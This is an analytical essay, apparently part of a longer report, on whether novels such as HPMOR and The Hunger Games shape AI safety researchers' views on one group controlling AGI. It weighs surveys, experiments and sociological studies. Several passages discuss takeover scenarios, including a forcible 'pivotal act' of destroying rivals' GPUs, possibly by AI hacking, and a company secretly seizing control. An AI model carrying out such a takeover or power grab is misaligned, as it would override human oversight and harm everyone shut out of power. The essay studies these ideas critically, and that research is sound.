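J. K. Rowling's original *Harry Potter* novels have the same villain as HPMOR, the would-be dictator Voldemort. *Harry Potter and the Deathly Donald* (Mutz, 2016) examined whether readers of the novels thought worse of Donald Trump, whom some commentators had compared to Voldemort. In late 2014 and early 2015, a representative sample of Americans reported which of the books they had read and which of the films they had seen. In early 2016, when Trump was running for president, 1,142 of them rated him on a scale from 0 to 100.

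Each book a person had read was associated with a rating of Trump about 2.3 points lower, or about 16 points lower for all seven, after adjusting for age, sex, education, party, political ideology, evangelical faith and social dominance orientation. Readers were also slightly more opposed to torture, the death penalty and killing terrorists, by 0.04 points per book on a four-point scale. Watching the films had no significant relationship with opinions of Trump or of these policies.

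Mutz emphasised that people had reported their reading before Trump entered politics, so their opinion of him as a candidate can't have influenced what they read. But the values behind that opinion could have. Someone who disliked aggressive leaders in 2005 might have enjoyed *Harry Potter* then and disliked Trump in 2016. The argument from timing doesn't apply to views on torture and the death penalty, because people reported those in the same survey as their reading.

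One of Mutz's checks compared people who had read at least one book with people who had read none, in case readers who disliked the message had given up early. Their ratings of Trump still differed by more than nine points. This check doesn't account for people who never started the books, and Mutz didn't adjust for how much people read in general. That omission matters more because Mutz found no such relationship for the films. Mutz had expected the books to matter more, partly because films leave out much of the characters' inner conflict. The results could also differ because people who read long novels differ politically from people who don't, whichever novels they read.

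If reading the Harry Potter books did change people's views, it made them less favourable to a leader who reminded them of Voldemort. But few supporters of a pivotal act would think they resemble Voldemort, and a reader could reject him and still think Harry should be in charge.

### Science fiction and killer robots

Someone who seized power with AI would probably need machines that could use force without human soldiers. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied attitudes to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of exploiting fears that come from films.

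Young and Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons and half afterwards, so only the first half had been reminded of science fiction. Young and Carpenter report at Good Authority that neither this reminder nor calling the weapons "killer robots" made a significant difference to people's views overall.

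People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder made the most devoted viewers even more opposed. Their viewing habits could reflect their existing attitudes, but the reminder was assigned at random. The stronger reaction is therefore some evidence that thinking about the films affected their answers, though studies that test several subgroups will sometimes find an effect in one by chance.

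AI researchers probably have more in common with these viewers than with the average American. If so, surveys that find science fiction has no effect on the public may underestimate its effect on AI researchers. Heavy viewers were less willing to let machines use force, but this doesn't mean they would oppose a small group that promised to keep its machines under human control.

### Experiments with writing about AI

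No known experiment has measured whether a story changes support for a singleton, a pivotal act or any other takeover by the makers of AI. The closest recent studies use non-fiction or measure views on other subjects.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to one of four short readings to compare how they react to different arguments for AI safety. One reading came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which gives a vivid account of the near future. Two were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that avoided the subject of catastrophe. The participants were unusually close to the population this report covers, but the study didn't test fiction or views about who should hold power.

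*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects what people think of it. It also had one group read a "Doomsday" packet of articles about severe, large-scale risks, to check whether a single reading session could produce a measurable change. People answered questions about AI before and after reading, so each person's change could be measured. The packets again contained articles, not stories.

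In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI to imagine how a distant policy risk might affect them personally. One version was about satellites and another was about cuts to science funding. The closer the risk felt, the more people's attitudes differed, and this relationship was about one and a half times as strong for satellites as for science funding. News organisations had covered science funding about thirty times as much as satellites over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. *The As-If Machine* suggests that vivid imagining may have more influence where people have not yet settled on an opinion.

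Most people have no settled opinion on whether one laboratory should control AGI, so a novel might sway them quite easily. People who have spent years arguing about it on LessWrong should be harder to sway. If so, a story would most affect newcomers to AI safety, particularly if they read it before they encountered the arguments.

### Rebellion and pre-emptive control

The rebels in *The Hunger Games* fight a government that is already killing their children. They are weaker than their enemy, need the public to join them, and want to break up a concentration of power. By contrast, a team that carried out a forcible pivotal act would be stronger than its opponents. It would attack people who had not yet harmed anybody, because it predicted they would, and it would probably act in secret. The attack would concentrate power in the team's hands, at least for a time.

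Jones and Paris also asked participants only what is justified if a government is unjust. This leaves out the most controversial parts of judging a pivotal act, which are whether the danger is real, whether anything milder would work, and whether the team carrying it out has the right to decide for everyone else.

The results for property damage and cyber-attacks most suggest greater acceptance of a pivotal act, since melting other people's GPUs would destroy property and an AI might do it by hacking. In the combined experiments, *The Hunger Games* raised the average answer from 28 to 34 for property damage and from 30 to 34 for cyber-attacks. It also made people more likely to agree that violence is sometimes necessary for justice. Some of that effect might carry over to a pivotal act if the story weakened a general reluctance to break the law for a good cause, but little would carry over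 if it only made people angrier at tyrants.

Observers can tell a rebellion from a seizure of power more easily than the people taking part can. Musk and his colleagues at OpenAI feared that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. Someone who is sure that a rival is about to rule the world can think of striking first as an early rebellion, even if everyone else regards it as a seizure of power. A taste for stories about rebels could then make taking control first more appealing.

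Other results suggest less acceptance. The small increase in support for political opposition suggests less support for rule by a group that nobody can challenge, though not less support for a singleton that is a democratic world republic. Mutz's readers disliked a leader whom they may have seen as domineering, and Young and Carpenter's science-fiction fans distrusted armed machines. The last two findings come largely from people who chose their own books and films.

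The findings on political trust and on Italian pupils' willingness to sign petitions have almost nothing to do with pre-emptive control. No participant in these experiments had to choose between a treaty and a takeover, the choice that divides people in AI safety.

The *Hunger Games* scenes also left out the part of the story most relevant to people who hope to overthrow a tyrant, because they stopped while the rebels were still fighting. In the last book, the rebels win, their president proposes a new Hunger Games with the Capitol's children, and Katniss kills her. Someone who reads the whole trilogy gets a strong warning about trusting the winners, and might be less willing than the participants were to give a rescuer unlimited power.

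Katniss and Tris are both rebels, so the experiments can't show whether people learn to favour rebellion or whatever a sympathetic hero does. The difference matters for stories about AI such as Tegmark's tale of the Omega Team, in which a well-meaning company secretly takes over and nobody rebels. The tale should make such a takeover seem more acceptable if readers come to approve of what the main characters do, but it should have little effect of this kind if they only learn to favour rebellion.

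## Whether the stories changed their readers or attracted them

In the *Hunger Games* studies, the experimenters decided who saw which story. AI researchers choose their own books, so a selection effect could explain any link between what they read and what they believe about power. There is some evidence about what they read and when, but almost none about what they believed beforehand.

### Twenty AI researchers and their books

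Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard (2022), in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They combined the interviews with earlier evidence and identified six areas in which literature plays a role. Dillon (2022), in *Tell me what you read (or watch)*, gives examples of each:

| Role of literature | Example |
|---|---|
| Research focus | William Gibson's *Neuromancer* made a team working on network technology think about a "cooler interface" |
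| Career choice | Asimov's robot stories made one researcher want to become an expert in cognitive robotics |
| Community formation | A major AI research centre named two communal areas after Asimov and Banks |
| Science communication | Researchers bring up *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein* to explain how their work differs |
| Ethical thinking | One researcher said *Madame Bovary* had helped to cultivate an ethical self-consciousness |
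| Modelling possible futures | Researchers mentioned the Culture novels, and the Bloomsbury group's life and writing as a model for a world without work |

Most of these influences are modest. The team that read *Neuromancer* already had its research ideas. A researcher who builds systems that respond to emotion said that Agatha Christie had improved her understanding of how people behave, but any good novelist might have done the same. Dillon warns that stories seldom inspire inventions directly, and that many famous examples are wrong or less clear-cut than they seem. Arthur C. Clarke, for instance, proposed the communications satellite in a letter to a magazine in 1945, not in a story. Clarke's fictional lift into space did lead the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky to spend six months trying to design one, without success.

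None of the six roles concerns who should control AI. The last two come closest, but a researcher can take the Culture as a picture of life after AGI and still have no opinion about how many laboratories should build it.

One interviewee took the names of the communal areas as a signal that it was important to read Asimov and Banks. Dillon thinks shared science fiction may bring some people into the field and keep others out, especially if, as the interviews suggested, most of the works that matter are by white men from Britain and America. If newcomers who already love Banks feel more at home at a research centre, it could fill up with his admirers even if his novels never changed anyone's opinions.

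Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard described their study as a pilot and called for larger studies to test their categories. They interviewed only AI researchers, so the study had no comparison group. To find out whether Asimov's stories make people more likely to become AI researchers, a study would also have to interview people in other fields, such as chemists and accountants. If the same share of them had loved Asimov as children, his stories would be a poor explanation for why some people chose AI.

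Twenty people are also too few to show how common an influence is. If one person in a random sample of twenty credits a novel with their choice of career, the share in the whole field could plausibly be from well under 1 per cent to about 25 per cent.

### How many people came through HPMOR

Much larger surveys have asked people how they found the rationalist community. *2022 Survey Results* covers 186 users of LessWrong, 51 of whom said they had found the site through HPMOR. They made up 28.8 per cent of those who answered the question. Search engines came second with 16.4 per cent, followed by friends with 13.6 per cent. HPMOR remained the most common answer in the next two years, with 28.5 per cent in 2023 and 21.9 per cent in 2024. In the 2024 survey, almost ten years after Yudkowsky finished the novel, 8 of the 42 respondents who had joined within the past year had come through it.

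These figures may exaggerate its importance. The survey is voluntary, and the number of respondents fell from 3,083 in 2016 to 186 in 2022. Those who still respond are probably unusually devoted to the site, and perhaps to its founder's novel. Only 18 per cent of the 2022 respondents worked in AI or studied it.

The community's tastes in fiction are more varied than its reputation suggests. When the 2022 survey asked for a favourite book, 113 people named about eighty different ones. HPMOR came first with 15 votes, followed by Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* with five and *Dune* with four. Twelve titles got at least two votes, but neither *Ender's Game* nor the Culture series was among them, so the founders' favourites may not be the community's.

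The survey asked about respondents' politics but not about who should control AI. About 34 per cent called themselves libertarians, 27 per cent liberals and 16 per cent social democrats. Only three people chose "reactionary". One would not expect these results if the novel had mainly attracted admirers of strong rulers. But political labels are a weak guide to views on AI control, because a libertarian who distrusts governments might prefer to have a private laboratory in charge of AGI.

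HPMOR matters less among effective altruists. In a 2024 survey, 111 people said a book had introduced them to the movement, and about five of them named HPMOR. Far more named non-fiction by the philosophers William MacAskill and Peter Singer. Other respondents mentioned the novel when they explained how LessWrong had introduced them, but the share of people introduced through LessWrong had fallen from 39 per cent in 2014 to less than 10 per cent.

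The novel HPMOR seems to have been somewhat more important for people close to AI safety. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety and effective altruism, surveyed 217 people, most of whom worked on protecting humanity's long-term future or were interested in doing so. Personal contacts had introduced about a quarter of them to these ideas. LessWrong and HPMOR accounted for a somewhat larger share of introductions than in that year's general survey of effective altruists. Half of the respondents had first encountered the ideas by the age of 20, and 27 per cent by 18. If stories most affect people who haven't yet settled on an opinion, many of the respondents were at a susceptible age.

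It can be hard even to say what introduced someone. Suppose a friend mentions HPMOR to a student, who loves it and then spends months on LessWrong. Open Philanthropy would credit the novel rather than the friend, reasoning that anyone could have recommended the book but no other book would have had the same effect. Its analyst, Eli Rose, admitted that the distinction might be "ill-advised and inconsistent".

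Respondents also rated Yudkowsky's works, which include his essays, among the strongest influences on them. But the survey was by invitation, and Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, described the results as "primarily data about success stories". The survey missed people who found the ideas off-putting and left. This could matter for beliefs about power, because if HPMOR puts off readers who dislike a boy overruling parliament, those who stay will be more comfortable with such heroes than the average reader, even if the novel has not changed their minds.

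### How far to trust people's own accounts

Some people credit the novel by name. Sonia Joseph told Bloomberg Businessweek (2023) that she first read HPMOR at 14 and read it four times in her teens. She then sought out Yudkowsky's other writing, which led her to rationalism and effective altruism. But she also said that the novel "very much appeals to smart outsiders", and she had been an ambitious girl who felt out of place at her school in suburban Massachusetts. By her own account, she was the sort of person the book attracts, so it may have introduced her to these movements without much changing what she wanted.

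Surveys may miss some people who came to AI safety through the novel, because fan fiction can be embarrassing. In a 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Scott Alexander wrote that he still meets MIT students who say in public that they work on AI safety because of something to do with their advisor, but "in private they admit it was the fanfic". Alexander was admitting a mistake, since he had originally doubted that writing HPMOR was a good use of Yudkowsky's time. He didn't say how many such students he had met, and students who confide in a famous rationalist blogger are more likely than most to be rationalists.

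The influences people name also depend on how they are asked. Open Philanthropy first asked respondents to list whatever had most helped them do good, then showed them 34 organisations, books and forums and asked which had helped most. Rose checked 50 people's answers in detail. About ten had named one of the 34 items unprompted but preferred a different one once they saw the list. Rose suspected that people asked whether something helped them sometimes answer the easier question of whether they like it. Fans of a novel would be especially likely to do this.

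Open Philanthropy warned that respondents might remember their younger selves as sharing their current beliefs more than they did. A researcher who now campaigns for a treaty may sincerely recall having always sided with Harry against Quirrell, even if Quirrell's speech impressed them at fifteen. A diary or an old forum post might correct such a memory, but interviews with adults can't.

### Free copies for olympiad winners

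Some people gave away copies of Yudkowsky's novel because they were confident it could recruit people. They concentrated on academic olympiads, in which school pupils compete to solve very hard problems, because they thought the winners might make good AI safety researchers. In 2019 effective altruists granted $28,000 to give copies to winners of two mathematics olympiads, and many people were angry that charity money was paying for fan fiction. Alexander later turned down a proposal to distribute the novel to students in Bangalore because he didn't want people to be angry with him too, but he didn't say he doubted it would work.

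The largest effort was in Russia, where a crowdfunding campaign paid for about 21,000 copies of a three-volume translation. Most of the first 15,000 went to backers, and more than 2,000 to libraries. From December 2022 the organisers also sent copies to olympiad winners. Samin (2025) reported in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* that about 1,500 students and former students had received the novel after winning Russian or international olympiads in mathematics, computer science or the natural sciences. They included more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics.

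Hardly anyone had followed up with the 1,500 recipients of the book. Samin said he had no time to. The organisers had sent one email about a fellowship to some recipients who were still at school, and a couple of them became fellows. Nobody knows how many recipients read the book, how many went into AI safety, or what they think about power.

Even if many did join the field, the book might not be the reason. The organisers sent it only to winners who asked for it, some of whom had already read it. The organisers also often enclosed *The Precipice* or *Human Compatible*, two non-fiction books that warn about AI. People with "nerdy/futurist personalities" are a natural fit for the novel, as a commenter observed in an earlier discussion, *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, and they are also a natural fit for AI research.

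Olympiad winners disagreed about the plan to give HPMOR to potential researchers. One International Mathematical Olympiad medallist called it extremely reasonable, and said that reading the novel ten years earlier was part of the reason he had gone into AI safety. Another saw no value in the plan. A participant in the same discussion believed that nearly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety had got there through HPMOR, but offered this only as an anecdote.

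### Joining the field and adopting a view about power

The surveys and personal accounts are fairly good evidence that HPMOR brought people to LessWrong and that some of them went on to work on AI safety, but they are not evidence that it taught anyone to favour a single AGI project. Someone might read the novel, join the field and spend a career trying to prevent AI-enabled coups. Yudkowsky and Critch belonged to the same community but disagreed about pivotal acts, and HPMOR could have recruited supporters of either.

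Samin thought the novel affected readers mostly by drawing them to related ideas in an enjoyable way, and much less through its own content. If he is right, it may still have influenced beliefs about power indirectly. A student might follow the novel to LessWrong, read *AGI Ruin* there and be convinced by its argument for a pivotal act. Without the novel, the student might never have found that argument. But a search engine could have led the student to it just as well, and the novel's plot would have had nothing to do with the student's conclusion.

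LessWrong's own survey could help test this. If Harry's story affects beliefs about power, people who arrived through HPMOR should hold somewhat different views from people who arrived through a search engine and have spent as long on the site. If the novel only brings people to the site, the two groups should hold similar views. The organisers would need to add a question about who should control AGI and recruit more respondents. The 2022 survey had 51 people in the first group and 29 in the second. Groups that small would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.65 standard deviations, which is roughly twice the average effect of a story on beliefs.

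### How selection can look like persuasion

Readers and non-readers of a story could hold very different views even if the story persuaded no one. Imagine 1,000 students, 200 of whom are strongly ambitious. A novel about a brilliant hero appeals to ambitious people, so 60 per cent of them read it, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Half of the ambitious students want one project to control AGI, perhaps because they imagine themselves running it, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Reading the novel doesn't change these proportions, yet 34 per cent of readers would favour such a project, compared with 14 per cent of non-readers.

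| Group | Students | Favour one controlling project | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious readers | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Other readers | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| **All readers** | **200** | **68** | **34%** |
| Ambitious non-readers | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Other non-readers | 720 | 72 | 10% |
| **All non-readers** | **800** | **112** | **14%** |

In an invented example, a book changes nobody's mind but attracts people who already favour a single AI project. A survey would find that 34 per cent of readers favour one, compared with 14 per cent of non-readers. This gap of 20 percentage points is larger than most stories could produce by persuasion.

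A researcher who knew exactly which students were ambitious could compare ambitious readers with ambitious non-readers and see that the novel made no difference. But ambition is hard to measure. Suppose that a quarter of the ambitious students say they aren't ambitious, and a quarter of the others say they are. Among students who call themselves ambitious, about 43 per cent of readers and 20 per cent of non-readers will then favour a single project. The novel will still appear to have a large effect after the researcher adjusts for ambition. Mutz's study of *Harry Potter* readers has the same weakness.

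The novel could still change the AI safety field in this example. If 30 per cent of readers join the field and 5 per cent of non-readers do, 26 per cent of the recruits will favour a single project, compared with 18 per cent of all the students. For anyone worried about what the field believes, this matters about as much as persuasion would, but the remedy is different. Recruiting from a wider range of people would help, but warning readers about Harry's mistakes would not.

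Selection can also hide persuasion. Suppose a novel attracts people who distrust authority, so that only 10 per cent of its readers favoured a single project before reading it, compared with 20 per cent of non-readers. If the novel doubles support among its readers, a survey will find 20 per cent support in both groups, and the novel will seem to have had no effect.

### Assigning the novel at random

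An experiment could rule out selection by randomly assigning who reads HPMOR. The experimenters would recruit students who had never read it, ask for their views on AI and power, then give half of them HPMOR and the other half a novel of similar length in which nobody rescues or rules the world. Six months or a year later, the experimenters would ask about power again in a survey that seemed unconnected with the books. They could describe a laboratory that is about to build AGI and ask whether it should stop its rivals, share control with them or hand the decision to governments.

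The number of students needed depends on the size of the effect. Researchers usually want 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. This means that the study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and only a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. For a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, each group needs about 15.7/*d*² people:

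| Difference between groups, in standard deviations | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 128 | 256 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 784 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 3,136 |

The first row corresponds to the average effect of stories on beliefs in Braddock and Dillard's review. Halving the expected effect quadruples the number of people a study needs, so a study sized to detect an effect of 0.35 would probably miss an effect of 0.1.

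These figures count people who answer the final survey, and they assume that everyone reads the book. HPMOR takes at least forty hours to read at 250 words a minute. If only half of the group finished it and the others were unaffected by it, a difference of 0.35 would shrink to 0.175, and each group would need about 512 people. Analyzing only those who finished would reintroduce selection bias, because the students who finish a very long novel are the ones who like it. Handing out an extract would be easier, but an extract from the beginning would leave out the ending, where Harry gains his secret power over the government.

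The experiment's main weakness is that students paid to read a novel are not much like Joseph, who found it at 14 and kept going back to it. They may never visit LessWrong or discuss the book with anyone. If HPMOR mainly changes a few people who love it, or changes them through the friends they make afterwards, the experiment could detect almost no effect even though the novel had changed those people's lives.

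### Comparing olympiad winners

A study of olympiad winners would better reflect how people really come across the novel. Researchers could ask winners the same questions about AI and power, then compare years or countries in which the organisers offered a free copy with those in which they didn't. The comparison would have to include winners who turned the offer down, since those who asked for the book selected themselves.

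Including winners whose reading the offer didn't change makes any effect harder to see. If the offer led 30 per cent of winners to read a novel they would otherwise have missed, and it changed those readers' beliefs by 0.35 standard deviations, the average difference between the groups would be about 0.1 standard deviations. To detect that, the study would need more than 1,400 winners in each group, nearly as many people as have received the book through the olympiad scheme so far.

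The more serious weakness is that the groups would differ in other ways. The Russian organisers began sending copies to winners in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT and ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Later winners might think differently about AI because they grew up using it, and differently about concentrated power because of the war. Winners in other countries have also used ChatGPT, but they haven't lived under the Russian government in wartime.

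Researchers could not compare olympiad winners with ordinary Russian students either. Portnaya argues in *How Russia's educational 'Olympiads' end up spreading anti-regime attitudes* that the olympiads give gifted children a liberal education inside an authoritarian state. Winners might therefore be more suspicious of unchecked power than their classmates, regardless of what they had read.

The organisers could avoid most of these problems by drawing lots. In January 2025 they still had about 6,000 copies and were asking for suggestions on how to use them. They could send the novel, without the non-fiction, to a random half of the winners who asked for it and make the other half wait a year or two. Both groups would want the book equally and would have lived through the same events. But the novel is free online, so a keen sixteen-year-old who lost the draw might well read it there.

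## How communities turn stories into shared assumptions

A story can change how a group behaves without changing any member's own views. An experiment that gave students a novel at random could miss this, because it would measure the effect on each reader separately. Suppose that ten people at an AI laboratory each privately think an international treaty is worth trying. They have all read HPMOR and like to joke that real governments resemble its Ministry of Magic. Each takes the jokes to mean that the other nine have given up on governments, so nobody suggests working on a treaty. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. A confidential survey would reveal that all ten support trying a treaty.

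Shared stories can also favour some proposals over others. A newcomer whose plan resembles a familiar plot can describe it in a sentence, while one with an unfamiliar plan may need ten minutes to explain it and may not be given that long.

### How small groups build a culture

In the 1970s, the sociologist Gary Alan Fine studied Little League, an American baseball league for children. He noticed that every team soon had its own nicknames, jokes and customs, and he called such a culture an *idioculture*. *Idioculture* (Fine and Fang, 2020) repeats his 1979 definition of the term as "a system of knowledge, beliefs, behaviors and customs" that the members of a group share, can refer to, and use as a basis for dealing with one another. Fine's *Tiny Publics* also describes idiocultures among restaurant workers, weather forecasters and high-school debaters.

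Fine thought that a joke or phrase had to meet several conditions to become part of a group's culture. Somebody in the group must know it, and members must be able to mention it without embarrassment. It must be useful to them and fit the group's status hierarchy. Finally, an event must prompt a member to bring it up.

HPMOR passes these tests easily on LessWrong. At a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, some attendees looked for questions that would split the group in half. The first that did was whether they were there because of HPMOR. Even those who answered no would have heard plenty about it from the others. The novel supplies short names for ideas that are awkward to explain, and its author founded the site, so quoting it there doesn't offend anyone important. People are more embarrassed to mention it outside the community, as Scott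 Alexander found with the MIT students who admitted only in private that the novel had brought them to AI safety. Researchers can therefore refer to a story often among colleagues while almost never citing it in their papers.

The design of a forum can also strengthen its culture. According to *From Paperclips to Bombs*, LessWrong's moderators check every newcomer's first contribution by hand, and users gain more voting power as they earn approval from others. This gives established members more say over which posts people see. It could help people who already write in the community's style, although the moderators say they look for quality, and a well-argued post in plain English might do just as well.

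When people leave a group, they take its phrases and beliefs with them. A researcher who moves from a Berkeley group house to a laboratory in London, for example, brings the house's jokes along. Fine and Hallett, in *Group Life*, attribute the spread of phrases and beliefs between groups to casual acquaintances, the media and people who belong to several groups.

This explains how a phrase spreads better than it explains how a group gains power. Ethical Politics' *Tiny Publics*, a critical discussion of Fine's book, uses Fine's own example of Little League to show this. The league began with one man, two friends, their wives and three local business sponsors, and it eventually received a charter from the American government. The nicknames a team invents don't explain that charter, and LessWrong's fondness for Harry Potter likewise doesn't explain why governments opened AI safety institutes.

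### What makes a vision of the future collective

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology at Harvard, and Sang-Hyun Kim developed a theory better suited to governments. In 2009 they compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials mostly presented nuclear power as a danger the state had to contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a way to build up the nation. The two countries regulated the same technology differently because they had different pictures of the society they wanted.

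Jasanoff and Kim called these pictures *sociotechnical imaginaries*. Carrigan's *The voyages of concepts* (2021) quotes Jasanoff's later definition, which begins "collectively held, institutionally stabilized and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". Under this definition, people must also expect to reach these futures through science and technology. A vision is collectively held if a group shares it, not just one enthusiast. It is institutionally stabilised once laws, budgets and organisations keep it going after its first supporters leave. People perform it publicly in ways such as speeches, demonstrations and official plans.

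The 2009 version of sociotechnical imaginaries concentrated on nations, according to *Shaping the future* (Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne). In a 2015 book, Jasanoff extended the idea to smaller groups, including companies and social movements (Futures Garden, *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*). Carrigan doubts that the idea works as well for these groups, especially its claim that a vision is collective. This doubt applies to the AI safety community. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher who has studied the community since 2022, told Hendrix (2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*) that she kept meeting people in effective-altruist merchandise who said they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

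Jasanoff's theory has an obvious place for novels. BSLS's *Jasanoff, Sheila and Sang-Hyun Kim (eds), Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017) points out that science fiction routinely shows technology and society changing together, whereas Jasanoff complained that many factual accounts keep them apart. But even a novel that everyone has read doesn't become an imaginary until somebody builds part of its world into an institution.

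The belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic meets the three conditions fairly well. It describes a feared future rather than a desirable one, but Jasanoff allows for shared fears as the other side of shared hopes. Thousands of people hold it, and they have argued for it in bestselling books and before parliaments. It also no longer depends on a few donors. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that government funding of the field overtook philanthropy around 2023, as about half a dozen national and international bodies began paying for research.

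The belief that one careful group should control AI fits the definition of an imaginary much less well. Critch heard dozens of people argue for a forcible pivotal act but thought the laboratories disagreed with them, and MIRI now campaigns for a treaty. OpenAI came closest to making the single-project idea institutional policy. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that was close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. OpenAI and the other developers have kept competing since then. Bensinger guessed that most people who thought a pivotal act necessary were keeping quiet about it. If he was right, they held the opinion privately, without the public performance that an imaginary requires.

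A weaker term, "vanguard vision", may fit better. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) borrows the term from the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner and his colleagues. It means a future that the people closest to a technology put forward with authority. Hassabis's plan for a secluded centre of elite scientists was such a vision, and it never developed much beyond that.

### Studies of the AI safety community

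Ahmed and her colleagues began their 2024 study because the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was about to give the community a lot of money. Some of it went to computer science professors, who used it to buy time off from teaching and saw it as just another grant. When Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in late 2022, Ahmed half expected the community to collapse too, but it grew.

According to Princeton CITP's summary of a talk by Ahmed, they examined four kinds of activity: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Together these can take up most of a person's working life. A student might read a book about superintelligence, join a campus group, find the forums, get career advice, and end up at an AI company, writing papers for the same forums in the evenings. Forecasts give everyone dates to argue about, and prizes pay outsiders to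 work on questions the community has chosen.

The study is good evidence of how an idea could travel from a forum to a laboratory or a ministry. It can't show what the same students would have believed if they had stayed away, because Ahmed and her colleagues observed the community and did not compare it with another. They also weren't studying novels. On the philosophy podcast Overthink's *Episode 101*, Ahmed described the community's canon as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, all non-fiction by Oxford philosophers. (*Superintelligence* does open with a fable, about sparrows who decide to find an owl to help them before they have worked out how to tame one.)

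For a second project, Ahmed and her colleagues interviewed people who work on AI alignment, asking what they did all day and how they would know they were succeeding. She told Overthink that most of them were very earnest and had various reasons for being there. She also thought the community had created a "self aggrandizing hero narrative". Her example was watermarking, which means marking text so that others can tell an AI wrote it. She considered this useful, ordinary engineering, and wondered why it had to come with talk of how history would remember the engineers.

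Interviews are better than documents for finding out how people see themselves, and one would expect a hero narrative if stories like HPMOR had shaped the community. But people who think they may be preventing human extinction have a good reason to feel important even if they never read novels. Ahmed is also an open critic of the field, and "self-aggrandizing" is her judgement, not the engineers' own. To separate the two explanations, she could compare alignment researchers who love heroic fiction with colleagues who have the same fears but don't enjoy such stories.

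Ahmed has since turned to fiction directly. Her talk *Fan Fiction, Science Fiction, and the Epistemic Community of AI Safety* introduced new fieldwork on the utopias and dystopias imagined by American engineers who work on AI. Fieldwork could reveal what documents leave out, such as who makes references to stories, who laughs at them, and whether anyone changes a plan because of one.

The philosopher Émile Torres, who was part of the movement for ten years and now opposes it, told Hendrix that profit explains at most half of why AI companies exist. Torres attributes the rest to a bundle of ideologies, including transhumanism and effective altruism, that promise a utopia built by superintelligent machines. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call the bundle TESCREAL, and Torres believes almost nobody would be talking about AGI without it. Hassabis and Legg belonged to these circles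 before they founded DeepMind, which is consistent with Torres's claim. Torres also has contacts at DeepMind who reject the outlook and just work on their own projects, which suggests that an ideology can contribute to a company's founding even if people who work there don't share it. Many of the people Torres describes also read novels, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

### Three manifestos and two essays

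Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for imaginaries in published texts by comparing one document from each of three camps. They chose MIRI's *The Problem* for people who argue that AI threatens everyone, Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* for people who want to build AI faster, and the research philosophy of Gebru's institute, DAIR, for critics of the harm AI does now. They examined the future each document describes, who wins and loses in it, how the document presents science, and how much people can still change.

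In Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading of MIRI, a government or laboratory that builds superintelligence briefly gains enormous strategic power, then loses it to the machine, along with everyone else. That account doesn't fit the idea that the community has learned to aspire to rule the world. Andreessen casts entrepreneurs as heroes and treats regulators as an obstacle. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that he associates worried people with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*, which uses fiction to dismiss a belief rather than spread one. DAIR wants communities to be able to refuse a technology altogether.

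The comparison uses only one text per camp, so it shows how three organisations present themselves but not where they got their ideas. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three pictures narrow what governments consider, but they did not trace whether any of them influenced a law. They cite a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, which compared the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany and found that all four described AI as inevitable and disruptive. Chinese and German officials probably didn't get this view from novels popular among programmers in Berkeley, so a belief that AI is inevitable is weak evidence that those novels influenced anyone.

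Barkett compared two essays from the autumn of 2024, Altman's roughly thousand-word *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is ten times longer. He found the same four rhetorical moves in both. Each man says he is not a prophet but still makes prophecies. Each also presents AGI as the next stage of history, admits some risks within a hopeful story, and makes companies like his own seem necessary without mentioning that they sell products.

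Because Altman and Amodei are rivals with different temperaments and good reason to sound different, Barkett concludes that they sound alike partly because they are in the same position. Anyone who runs a company that is trying to build AGI has to explain why it should exist. If he is right, a chief executive who had never read a science-fiction novel would write much the same essay. He allows that imitation and market pressure may also have played a part, and two essays are too few to rule that out. He also says that close reading can't establish whether readers believed either of them.

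In his view, such essays make other arrangements hard to imagine because they never describe a future in which somebody else governs AGI. This claim seems too strong for Amodei's essays. In *Machines of Loving Grace* Amodei already discussed which countries should lead, and in his 2026 essay he named AI companies among those that might seize power.

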